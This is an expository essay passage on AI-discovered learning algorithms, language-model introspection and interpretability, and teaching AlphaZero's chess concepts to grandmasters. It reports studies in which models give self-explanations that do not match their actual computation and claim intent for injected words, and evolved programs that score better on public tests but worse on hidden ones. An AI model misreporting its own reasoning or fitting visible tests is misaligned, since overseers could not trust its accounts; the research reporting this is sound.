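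Oh and colleagues ran the search on two collections of games. *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a blog summary of the article, gives these details:

| | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Games in the search | 57 Atari games | Atari, ProcGen (games with random levels) and DMLab-30 (3D tasks) |
| Computing | 1,024 of Google's TPUv3 cores for 64 hours | 2,048 cores for 60 hours |
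| Atari | Average of 13.86 over the middle half of scores, above published hand-designed rules | Similar |
| ProcGen | Better than published methods, without having been part of the search | Better still, but part of the search |
| Crafter, a survival game outside both searches | Competitive | Human level |

Disco57 also reached third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition in NetHack, a dungeon game that was not part of its search. Disco103 came close to the best published result on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that was also absent from its search. Oh and colleagues add that the rules worked for agents with far more weights and data than those in the search. These results show that the rules captured more than how to master Atari games.

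### What does the rule compute?

DQN's main idea can be stated in one sentence, while the Disco103 meta-network has 754,778 weights, according to the model page for Asystemoffields's *disco-103*, a version for another programming framework.

Oh and colleagues could describe some of what the unassigned numbers had come to represent. The numbers carry information about events a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards, and about how undecided the agent will be between its possible actions. *Paper Notes* adds that they often spike shortly before an important event, and that they depend on different parts of the screen than the agent's action choices do. When the researchers altered the predictions for later moments, the targets for the present changed a great deal, which shows that the rule uses its own predictions to set what the agent learns now. Human-designed rules such as DQN do that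 too, so the search had rediscovered at least one familiar idea.

These observations are useful descriptions of what the numbers correlate with, but they don't provide a formula that could replace the meta-network. *Paper Notes* concludes that nobody has a clean theory of what each signal means. People can follow every step of DiscoRL and predict some features of its behaviour. They can improve it by running the search again with more games, but they can't yet look at the weights and decide which part to change.

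This matters when someone uses the rule in a new setting. Gaspard (2026) tested Disco103 independently in *GREMLIN*, using it to train small agents that received short lists of numbers instead of images. For the Atari games, these were the 128 bytes of the console's memory. Each agent trained for 4 million steps, and the figures are averages over five agents.

| Game | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
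| Acrobot | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

Higher is better in every row, so DQN won four of the six. On Breakout, agents trained with Disco103 barely did better than agents trained with a random, untrained rule, which averaged 1.4. Disco103 was in a sense developed for Breakout, which is one of the 57 Atari games. The test isn't a fair repeat of the original experiment, which used large networks, images and much longer training. Gaspard notes that an unsuitable learning rate or too small an agent can limit even a useful rule. If the rule were written in equations, researchers could at least check which of its assumptions had failed, but with Disco103 they have to run more experiments.

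Results with several agents are also mixed. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested Disco103 alongside other learning agents, which the search had not included. In Overcooked, a shared-kitchen game, agents trained by a standard human-designed method scored 18.49 with their usual partners but only 2.99 with unfamiliar ones. Disco103's agents scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners. In short runs of a navigation task, though, teams using Disco103 appeared to improve while the agent it was training got slightly worse when tested with its original partner. Luo and Li call their findings "laws", which overstates results from a few simulators. Their experiments do show that the rule's good results with single agents were a poor guide to how it would perform when several agents learned together.

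### When the search writes code

An automated search can find learning methods that people understand. An earlier Google Research project, *AutoML-Zero*, evolved programs instead of weights. Starting from simple programs, it reinvented gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, even though nobody had supplied the gradient as a building block. On small classification tasks, the evolved program beat human designs of similar complexity. People could recognise its main ideas because researchers had already thought of them.

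Newer systems use language models to write the changes. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) combines language models with automatic tests of the programs they write. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) applied it to methods for games such as poker, in which players can't see all the cards. One such method, counterfactual regret minimisation, plays repeatedly against itself. After each round, it calculates how much better each alternative action would have done, which is that action's "regret". It then chooses actions with high accumulated regret more often. Its final strategy is an average of the strategies from all the rounds.

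AlphaEvolve started from a human-written version. In each generation it used Gemini 2.5 Pro to modify the code, scored the new program on four small games and kept the programs that ran. The score was exploitability, roughly how much players could gain by switching to the best reply. The best program had the lowest exploitability of all the methods tested on 15 of 18 games. Of those 18, 14 were not used in the search.

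The program was complicated, so Li and colleagues removed features to see which were needed, much as Fung did with the sorting program. One feature tracked how volatile the regrets were. Without it, exploitability was typically about seven times higher on the games used in the search but only about 7% higher on the other games. Three other features mattered on both sets of games. The program leaves the first 500 rounds out of its average strategy, so early mistakes don't affect the answer. It quickly reduces the weight given to an action's past bad results, and it adjusts in advance for predicted results. Removing the 500-round delay alone made exploitability about 100 times higher on the games outside the search.

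Li and colleagues then wrote a simpler version with only those three features. Its exploitability was typically about six times the original's on the games from the search, but about a quarter lower on the unfamiliar games. People therefore understood the machine's discovery well enough to modify it for a purpose, and their version generalised better. Some of the original's complexity only fitted it to four small games, so nobody needed to understand that part as a principle.

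Readable code can still contain choices that nobody can justify. The delay of 500 rounds is half of the 1,000 rounds in the tests. Some delay helps because early strategies are noisy, but that doesn't explain why it should be 500 rounds. Users with a different number of rounds would have to find out for themselves what delay works.

Not every improvement from such a search is a new idea either. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve on mathematical and programming problems. The most common kind of edit adjusted a number in the existing program. Changes to a program's structure were among the edits most likely to help, but the systems made them less often. About 30% of the lines they added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. For two of the four systems, programs that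 scored better on the public tests did worse on hidden ones in at least 30% of the programming tasks attempted.

Other teams have searched for the same kind of learning rule as DiscoRL, but in code. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) represents each update rule as a program. Every candidate uses the same type of agent, optimiser and training loop, so the search can change only how the agent learns from experience. If such a search found a readable rule that performed as well as a meta-network, the network's opaque rule would be unnecessary. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) complained in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers had hardly compared the available approaches.

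Automated searches also design networks. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built ASI-Evolve, which proposes changes to training data, architectures and learning algorithms and runs its own experiments. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* reports that an attention mechanism designed by the system raised a benchmark score by 0.97 points, compared with 0.34 for a human-designed improvement. New Atlas describes this as improving itself "nearly three times faster", but the figures compare the size of the two gains, not their speed. People supplied the initial ideas and a lot of prior knowledge.

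People can read the architectures ASI-Evolve proposes because they are code, but the weights of the trained networks are as hard to interpret as any other network's.

### How general are these discoveries?

Disco103 comes closest to a model of intelligence, because it is a way of acquiring skills and it works in environments that were not used in the search that found it. But it covers only one part of problem-solving, which is how to change an agent in response to reward. People chose the agent's architecture, the kinds of output it produces and how targets change its weights. Someone also has to supply a reward, which is easy in a game with a score and much harder for most things people want done. *Paper Notes* points out that the best evidence comes from games with a fixed set of possible actions, and is of little use for judging how well the method would control a robot.

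The rule's range also depends on the games that people provided. Gaspard tried to remove that dependence by using random neural networks as games. Sixteen of these were enough to produce a rule that did better than its untrained starting point on all 26 test games, including six that people had designed, though it lost to DQN on those six. The search used only about 225 million steps of experience, compared with roughly 34 billion for Disco57, so the result may reflect the small size of the search more than the quality of the idea.

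DiscoRL complicates the division that Sutton, and Lillicrap and Kording, drew between simple methods and complicated contents, because a network learned part of DiscoRL's method. The learned rule came from a process one level up, which someone wrote in ordinary code and which people understand. An automated search could in principle replace that process too. Wen (2026) surveys such attempts in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and finds that some systems have improved how they make later improvements, though only in limited settings, and that none has shown unrestricted or reliably accelerating progress.

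Nothing here suggests that Disco103 is inherently opaque. Google DeepMind has released its weights, so anyone can run it, alter it and look for patterns, as Nanda and colleagues did with a network that had learned addition. But Nanda's team knew what a correct sum was and already had the mathematics they needed. Researchers who study Disco103 don't know what the best learning rule looks like, or whether the concepts they need to describe this one already exist.

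## Could an AI recognise the model it works by?

Disco103 trains agents to play games, but it can't describe its own rule because it outputs only targets for those agents. A language model can describe what it does, though the description may be wrong. Even people can use a method without knowing what it is. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites research in which people gave plausible but invented accounts of their own thinking, and failed to notice that someone had swapped the outcome of a choice they had just made.

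### What recognition would require

Suppose an AI produced a description of how it solves problems. To show that it had recognised the model it works by, it would need four things:

- A representation of its own procedure. The system must hold the procedure in a form it can use to answer questions, and must connect it with itself. The list-sorting network follows McDougall's rule but has no way to state it.
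- Evidence that the representation is accurate. The description must match what happens inside the system, because many different procedures give the same answers.
- A test that each part is necessary. Someone removes a part and checks whether the ability it supposedly supports fails.
- A test that the parts suffice. Someone builds a system from the description alone and checks whether it works.

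These tests would distinguish recognition from a good guess, and a description can pass one of them while failing another. They would not prove that the model is the smallest possible, which nobody can prove in general.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds two-digit numbers. The researchers built an approximate copy of the network from "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to concepts people recognise, and followed which features influenced the answer.

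The network used two paths at once to add 36 and 59. One estimated the size of the sum, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92". The other computed the last digit exactly, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it gave the schoolbook method: 6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. The same features were active in that conversation as in the bare sum. According to Lindsey and colleagues, Claude's explanation didn't match its computation because it learned the two separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add as training adjusted its weights until the answers came out right.

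Claude's explanation is a good model of addition. It passes the test of sufficiency because a programmer could build a calculator from it, but it isn't an accurate account of how Claude got 95. The researchers' account is more accurate but isn't sufficient, because anyone building an adder from it would still have to work out how to keep the estimate close enough. If the estimate had been 89 instead of 92, the closest number ending in 5 would have been 85.

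The researchers tested one part of their account by swapping one feature in Claude for another. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Claude has to predict the year, which it can get by adding 36 to 1959. When they replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if these features supply the last digit.

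Even with these tools, they got satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and into only a small fraction of the mechanisms in those. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a different method in three other language models. Those models represent numbers as a helix and add them with a "Clock" algorithm, which resembles the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues found. The accounts may differ because the models add differently. But researchers can check a model's account of itself only against an outside account, and even for addition those are incomplete.

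### Noticing an inserted concept

Researchers can get round this difficulty by putting something into the network, so that they know part of the right answer in advance. Lindsey (2026) did this with several Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Anthropic first reported the results in October 2025, in *Signs of introspection in large language models*.

Lindsey represented the concept "dust", for example, by recording the model's activity just before it answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracting its average activity for other words. The difference is a list of numbers that stands for the concept. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might have inserted a thought into its processing, asked whether it detected one, and added those numbers to its activity while it answered. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an inserted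 thought before mentioning the word, and named the right concept.

Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer along with Opus 4, succeeded about 20% of the time when the insertion was made at the most favourable strength and about two-thirds of the way through the network.

Lindsey took several steps to exclude false reports. In 100 trials with nothing inserted, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect a thought, although some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals often did. Inserting concepts during unrelated questions whose normal answer was no did not make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often, which is evidence against a general bias towards yes. Lindsey also tested whether the model claimed detections only as a way to bring up the inserted concept, such as dust. In this version, a model that detected nothing could talk about any concept, and Opus 4.1 still succeeded in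 18% of 50 trials.

In one failed trial, Lindsey inserted "ocean" and the model denied detecting anything, adding that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. Networks that had not gone through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, reported inserted concepts no more often than they raised false alarms. Macar, Yang and colleagues also found, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, that the ability comes largely from post-training.

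Another experiment shows how easily a model can be wrong about itself. Lindsey forced an irrelevant word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's answer, and the model then called it an accident. When Lindsey also inserted the concept of bread into the model's internal activity before that answer, the model said it had meant to use the word. It was evidently consulting its earlier internal state, which is a real form of self-knowledge, but it couldn't tell that Lindsey had tampered with that state.

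### Is it self-knowledge or an alarm?

Mahowald (2026) repeated the insertion experiment extensively on large open models. The models could detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably identify the inserted concept, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple".

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* describes a more basic doubt, that models may be detecting anomalies in general rather than examining themselves, because they cannot reliably distinguish a change to their internal states from a change to the text they were given. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identified components inside a model that affect whether it reports an insertion and which position it names. This makes it harder to dismiss the reports as mere talk, but a general anomaly detector would also have components that affect its reports.

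Other researchers have asked whether a model has information about itself that an observer couldn't learn from its behaviour. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results mixed. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Song and colleagues compared models' stated judgments about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities they assigned to sentences. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) notes that similarity between models largely explained any apparent advantage in that study.

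*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which comes closest to testing knowledge of a procedure. They trained models to make choices by giving randomly chosen weights to different attributes, then asked the models how heavily they had weighted each one. The answers correlated with the true weights at 0.54 and 0.50, where 1 would be a perfect match. Models without the training couldn't guess the weights, so the answers did not come from common sense. But training may have stored a fact about the model's preferences alongside the preferences, much as a person can know their blood type without sensing it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* also reports a negative result of its own, that a simple classifier that saw only the model's input did as well as the model in the tasks examined.

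Some internal states don't appear in a model's reports. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers inserted a pattern associated with pain into a model. The pattern changed the model's behaviour, and they could still detect it at the point where the model formed its answer. They could also train the model to name it without error. But in all tests without this training, the model reported pain no more often than in matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. Asking a model about a state can also change that state. *Don't Ask* (2026) found this when models rated their own states with numbers, and advises against using such ratings unless researchers have shown that they track the state as it was before the question.

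Even a model with a perfect score on insertion tests would be able to identify only what it was processing at that moment. It could report "dust" without being able to explain how it recognises dust or works out the answer to a question about it.

### Training a model to explain its parts

If models don't already explain themselves well, researchers can train them to. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained various models to explain a frozen copy of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. One of the models they trained was another copy of the same Llama model.

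One task was to describe features. If a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The researchers fed each feature's numbers into the explainer as if they were a word, and trained it to produce the description that standard interpretability methods had already given. They then tested it on features it hadn't seen, and another language model scored how well its descriptions matched the existing ones.

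| Explainer | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the same model as the target | 76 |
| Llama 3 8B, a close relative | 77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, a larger relative, with its internal representations first aligned to the target's | 74 |
| The same larger model without that alignment | 64 |
| Qwen3 8B, an unrelated model | 70 |
| Copying the description of the most similar known feature | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training | 40 |

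Training therefore helped a great deal, and the target's copy did better than a much larger model whose representations had not been aligned with the target's. Li and colleagues call this advantage "privileged access". But the close relative did just as well as the copy, so the advantage seems to come from similar internal representations, and a model can also have it when explaining another model like itself.

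They also trained explainers to predict how the target's output would change if someone replaced part of its activity or removed part of its input. For example, an explainer might predict how the target would complete "Paris is the capital of" if some of its activity were replaced with activity from "Rome is the capital of". Models again tended to explain themselves better than other models explained them. An AI that can predict the effects of such changes has started to understand itself in the way that matters for modifying a system, though only for the kinds of change it practised on.

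The explainers learned from descriptions produced by methods that examine a network from outside. Training lets them produce such descriptions faster, but it also passes on the errors in them. Even an accurate list of features is closer to a list of parts than to a procedure.

### Which internal states a model can put into words

An AI could have an accurate internal representation and still be unable to report it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic investigated what distinguishes the representations a model can report from those it cannot. For each word or word fragment in a Claude model's vocabulary, they calculated the pattern of change in the network's activity that would, on average over a thousand texts, make the model more likely to say it at that point or later. The J-space is their name for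 the part of the activity that can be made by combining a few of these patterns, typically no more than 25 at a time.

The J-space holds only a small part of what the network represents. When the researchers extracted representations of concepts, as Lindsey had, typically only 6–7% of the variance lay in the J-space. Yet changing that small part affected the model's answers far more than changing the rest. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They tried to switch its choice, for example from soccer to rugby, by changing the network's activity. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they changed only the part in the J-space, and in 5% when they changed only the rest with equal force.

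Some reasoning steps appear in the J-space but not in the answer. While Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, 42 and 49 came to the top of the J-space at successively later layers. When Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the J-space. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

Other processing bypasses the J-space. Sonnet 4.5 could continue a passage with lines of even length and break the lines in about the right place, so it must have been tracking their length. But no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping any count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked how long a line was, the number appeared, the model answered 46, and the same swap changed its answer to 65. The network had been using information that became reportable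 only when the model was asked for it.

That result is encouraging for self-knowledge, but only the count became reportable, not the method of counting. Similarly, the values 21 and 42 in the arithmetic experiment are in the J-space, but nothing in the experiment suggests that the model could also report how it added 4 and 17. If most of a model's skill consists of such automatic steps, it could give an honest account of its thoughts and still leave out most of what makes it capable. Anthropic says the J-space plays no role in most of what a language model does, such as speaking fluently and recalling simple facts.

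The method's limits make this less certain. It finds only concepts that have a one-token name, and it lists them without showing how the model connects them, so a model might be able to report more than the J-space contains. The evidence also comes mainly from Anthropic's own models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

### Studying a network from outside

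An AI could study its own weights as a scientist would, by measuring activity, proposing explanations and running experiments. It could learn how it works this way without introspection or any other special access to its own states. It could also work on a frozen copy of itself, so that the model it was studying wouldn't change during the study.

AI systems already do part of this work. In automated interpretability, a language model writes a description of a feature from texts on which the feature is highly active. A second model, called a simulator, uses only the description to predict where the feature will be active in other text. The correlation between the predictions and the feature's real activity measures how good the description is.

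Li and colleagues report that the existing labels for their target's features had a score of about 0.43 on this measure, which corresponds to less than a fifth of the variation in a feature's activity. The explainer they trained on such labels scored 0.45. Some of the shortfall may come from the simulator, which can misread a good description. Still, each description is a rough guide to only one feature, and the target had 131,000 features at each layer.

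AI can do much better on very small systems. For some six-state Turing machines, Dos Santos and colleagues' system had both a representation of the procedure and proof that it was accurate. However, the AI was studying those machines, not itself.

The outside route to a model of intelligence looks more promising to me than introspection, because it can reach processing that never becomes reportable. But an AI searching billions of weights needs some idea of what it is looking for, and people face the same obstacle with Disco103.

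### How many of the requirements do current systems meet?

Current language models partly meet the requirement to represent how they work. They can sometimes report a concept they are processing, and with training they can describe features or state how they weigh options. None of the studies of these abilities found a model that represents the general procedure it uses to solve problems. Researchers have also checked the accuracy of these narrow reports and often found them wrong.

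Researchers have tested whether particular parts are necessary, but they chose and ran the tests themselves. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, suppressed the strongest patterns in Sonnet 4.5's J-space. Sonnet's accuracy on questions that need an unspoken intermediate step fell to almost zero, while its performance on multiple-choice questions and judgments of grammar hardly changed. They also disabled the 1% of attention heads, in the layers where the J-space is active, that best relayed its contents. Sonnet's reports of inserted concepts fell from 54% of trials to 9%, but disabling the same number of random heads did not lower the rate. An AI with access to its own weights could run such tests itself. To show that it had recognised the model it works by, it would have to predict which abilities each removal would destroy.

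Sufficiency is the furthest from being met. Even for addition, a builder has to know what the system must handle. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) deals with small networks that add two five-digit numbers, which gives ten billion possible sums. One of the hardest is 55555 + 44445, where the carry passes through every digit. Such cases make up only 0.002% of sums, so a system built from a faulty description could pass thousands of random tests. People can list all the awkward cases in advance for addition, but not for open-ended problems.

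A language model can, however, already write out the kind of short training recipe that Lillicrap and Kording discussed, and a developer with enough data and computing power could use it to train a similar model. Lindsey points out that a model can correctly call itself a transformer because training taught it to, without inspecting anything inside itself. Its knowledge of the recipe likewise comes from what people have written, and it leaves out the procedures that training produces.

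## Could an AI explain such a model to people?

An AI system that had worked out how it solves problems might still be unable to explain this to people. They might lack the concepts the explanation uses, or be able to learn them only through teaching that nobody knows how to give. They might also be satisfied with a false explanation.

### Do different minds arrive at the same concepts?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks very different minds often come to use roughly the same concepts. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world favours certain concepts, so minds that learn to predict the same environment will end up sharing them. If he is right, an AI's model of intelligence might contain few concepts that people couldn't recognise.

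Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples. A handful can't single out one meaning among all the possible ones, so babies must already have narrowed down the candidates. But two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal structures, a reason for doubt that the philosopher W. V. Quine had made familiar. Wentworth and Lorell therefore ask when one agent can be sure that its concepts translate into another's.

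They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about the same two observations. Each explains what the observations have in common with hidden variables, called latents. For example, the observations might be the exact states of two well-separated regions of a gas that has settled to an even temperature. Temperature then has two useful properties:

- **Mediation:** once you know the temperature, examining one region tells you nothing more about the other.
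- **Redundancy:** you can work out the temperature from either region alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent with both properties "natural". They prove that if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's latent mediates, then Bob's latent determines Alice's. If Bob's latent left open whether the gas was at 20°C or 30°C, examining one region would settle the temperature and so tell him something new about the other region, which means his latent would not mediate. Bob's latent must therefore fix the temperature, even if he has no word for it.

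No condition weaker than redundancy gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use the complete state of either region as his latent, because either one trivially accounts for everything the regions share. Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable from each region alone, which is what redundancy means.

Exact natural latents are unusual, but the theorems allow for small errors. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, the two batches disagree only about 2% of the time. The majority side is therefore almost redundant, and the coin's bias almost determines it.

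This is encouraging for everyday concepts, but less so for a new model of intelligence. The theorem covers only observations about which Alice and Bob make the same predictions, but an AI's model would be most valuable where it predicted things that people could not. Bob's latent can also determine Alice's without Bob being able to calculate hers. For instance, a 600-digit number determines its prime factors, but finding them may be infeasible. Some sets of observations have no natural latent, and nobody has shown that the behaviour of intelligent systems has one.

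*What Capable Agents Must Know*, a 2026 conference paper, summarises the proof of another theorem. If two agents both approach the best possible performance on the same family of tasks, an invertible mapping must exist between their internal representations. The author expects robots that master human tasks to represent the world much as people do. But the theorem doesn't apply to tasks on which an AI does far better than people, and those are the tasks we would most want the AI to explain. An invertible mapping can also be useless to a learner. Encryption is invertible, but a person without the key can't read the message.

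### How similar are trained networks?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that AI models converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if one learns from images and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

Researchers test this by comparing what each network treats as similar, because networks differ in size and their individual neurons usually can't be matched up. One measure, mutual nearest neighbours, compares the inputs each network places closest to a given input. Suppose an image model places a photograph of a wolf closest to those of a dog, a fox and a coyote, while a language model places the wolf's caption closest to those of the dog, the fox and a sheep. They share two neighbours out of three. The score is the average overlap across many inputs.

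Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs at once, so it also reflects the overall arrangement. A third method, stitching, tests function more directly. Researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and see whether the combination still works. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes stitching as a rigorous test of whether networks' internal representations are interchangeable.

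Huh and colleagues found that more capable models shared more neighbours, but the overlap between vision and language models reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. They did not know whether noise explained the remaining gap.

Some of the apparent convergence may be due to chance. Researchers often compare many layers of one model with many layers of another and report the best match, which gives larger models more opportunities to score well by luck. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling the data to measure the score that chance alone would produce. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises their results. The rise in CKA with model size largely disappeared, but the rise in neighbour overlap remained, so larger models increasingly agreed about which things are neighbours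 but not about the distances between them.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in October, in *From Plato to Aristotle*, that the correction can itself remove the trend when researchers apply it to the best match over many layers. They think the question of global convergence is still open.

Even a high similarity score need not come from anything the networks have learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average similarity score (CKA) of 0.864 between untrained networks, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. Much of the similarity may therefore come from their shared architecture. Similarity between the trained models was concentrated in the layers that process the input, and was greatest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Models may represent a question in the same way but work out the answer differently, and an explanation of intelligence would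 have to cover how they work it out.

The result also depends on how much difference between networks the comparison ignores. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) warns that comparisons that ignore too much can make convergence almost trivial on a limited sample. For example, if two networks each use 1,000 numbers to represent each of 100 inputs, some linear formula will almost always convert one set of representations into the other exactly, whatever the networks have learned. Requiring all distances between representations to match is too strict, because networks of different designs generally can't do that.

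Researchers still disagree about what the evidence for convergence shows. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls it "overwhelming", but finds no consensus on what the models are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of this evidence may be spurious correlation.

### Why agreement among AIs is not agreement with people

Language models have similar architectures and training methods, and they learn from much of the same text. They could therefore agree with one another for reasons unrelated to how people think, so their agreement doesn't mean that people would give the same answer.

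A direct comparison with people would be better evidence, and *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) sets one up. If brains and models share an ideal representation, then whatever makes models more alike, such as greater size or competence, should also make them more like recordings of brain activity. But even a close match would leave some doubt about whether an AI could explain a model of intelligence to people, because people can't describe most of what their own brains represent.

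Chess provides cleaner evidence, because DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found many human chess concepts in its network. AlphaZero can't have copied these from people, but the rules of chess may explain much of the overlap, because they make some ideas useful to anyone who plays well.

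The overlap doesn't show whether people can learn the concepts AlphaZero has and they lack. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect superhuman systems to have more and more such concepts. They think the gap seemed to narrow while machines were catching up with people, but will widen as machines move ahead. If so, people will need ways to learn concepts they don't already share with machines.

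### Finding a chess concept that people might not have

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract new chess ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to grandmasters. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that can help another player solve a task, and represented it inside the network as a vector, or list of numbers.

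AlphaZero's network turns each position into numbers, and AlphaZero also searches through possible continuations. For each position, the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with clearly worse ones. They looked for a vector v that met this condition:

```
make |v1| + |v2| + ... as small as possible
so that v · z_good(t) ≥ v · z_bad(t) at every step t
```

Here z_good(t) is the network's activity t moves into the preferred continuation, and z_bad(t) is its activity at the same point in a worse one. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, which gives a score for how strongly a position shows the concept. Keeping the entries of v small leaves most of them at zero, so the concept uses only a few parts of the network. A vector of zeros would meet the condition as written, so a usable version must exclude it. If the plan works by avoiding something, the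 inequality is reversed.

The researchers used positions from AlphaZero's games in which two late versions of the program disagreed about the best move, because concepts that explained these disagreements were likely to be sophisticated. The stronger version was 75 points ahead on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, so it would be expected to score about 61% against the other.

Most of the candidates were still useless for teaching, because some were already familiar and others applied to only one position. The researchers used two filters.

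The researchers tested whether another network could learn each concept. As the student, they used the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time on positions that used the concept. They trained the student on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Filtering the candidate concepts with this test removed 97.6% of them. In the examples they report, students trained on the concept improved much more than those trained on random positions. Fifty passes through a small set of examples could match 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary self-play training.

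To test whether each concept was new to people, the researchers fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. In one late layer, the network's activity varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept from the main directions in each set, and kept it only if AlphaZero's directions did better no matter how many they used. This removed another 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

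The novelty filter measures what is missing from human games as AlphaZero's network represents them. It may therefore count an idea as new when a grandmaster already knows it, because the idea rarely appears in play. The teachability filter has a similar weakness, since an earlier version of AlphaZero may learn a concept more easily than a person can.

### What four grandmasters learned

The four students were among the strongest players in the world. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) name them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave in an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*.

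Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts. They first tried to solve about four puzzles per concept without help. They then saw the same puzzles with the moves AlphaZero chose and some of the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last stages at random. They never gave the grandmasters a name or description for any concept.

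| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it somewhere else, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then moved it to the same square. The advanced pawn weakens the position of Black's king, which makes the detour worthwhile even though it gives Black an extra pawn move. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better game, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had stayed where it was. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

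The teaching didn't always work. One grandmaster solved a puzzle about valuing space and active pieces over material, but failed a later puzzle on the same theme. The player had considered AlphaZero's pawn advance and rejected it because Black could defend the extra material with a rook. In AlphaZero's evaluation, the rook would be badly placed there.

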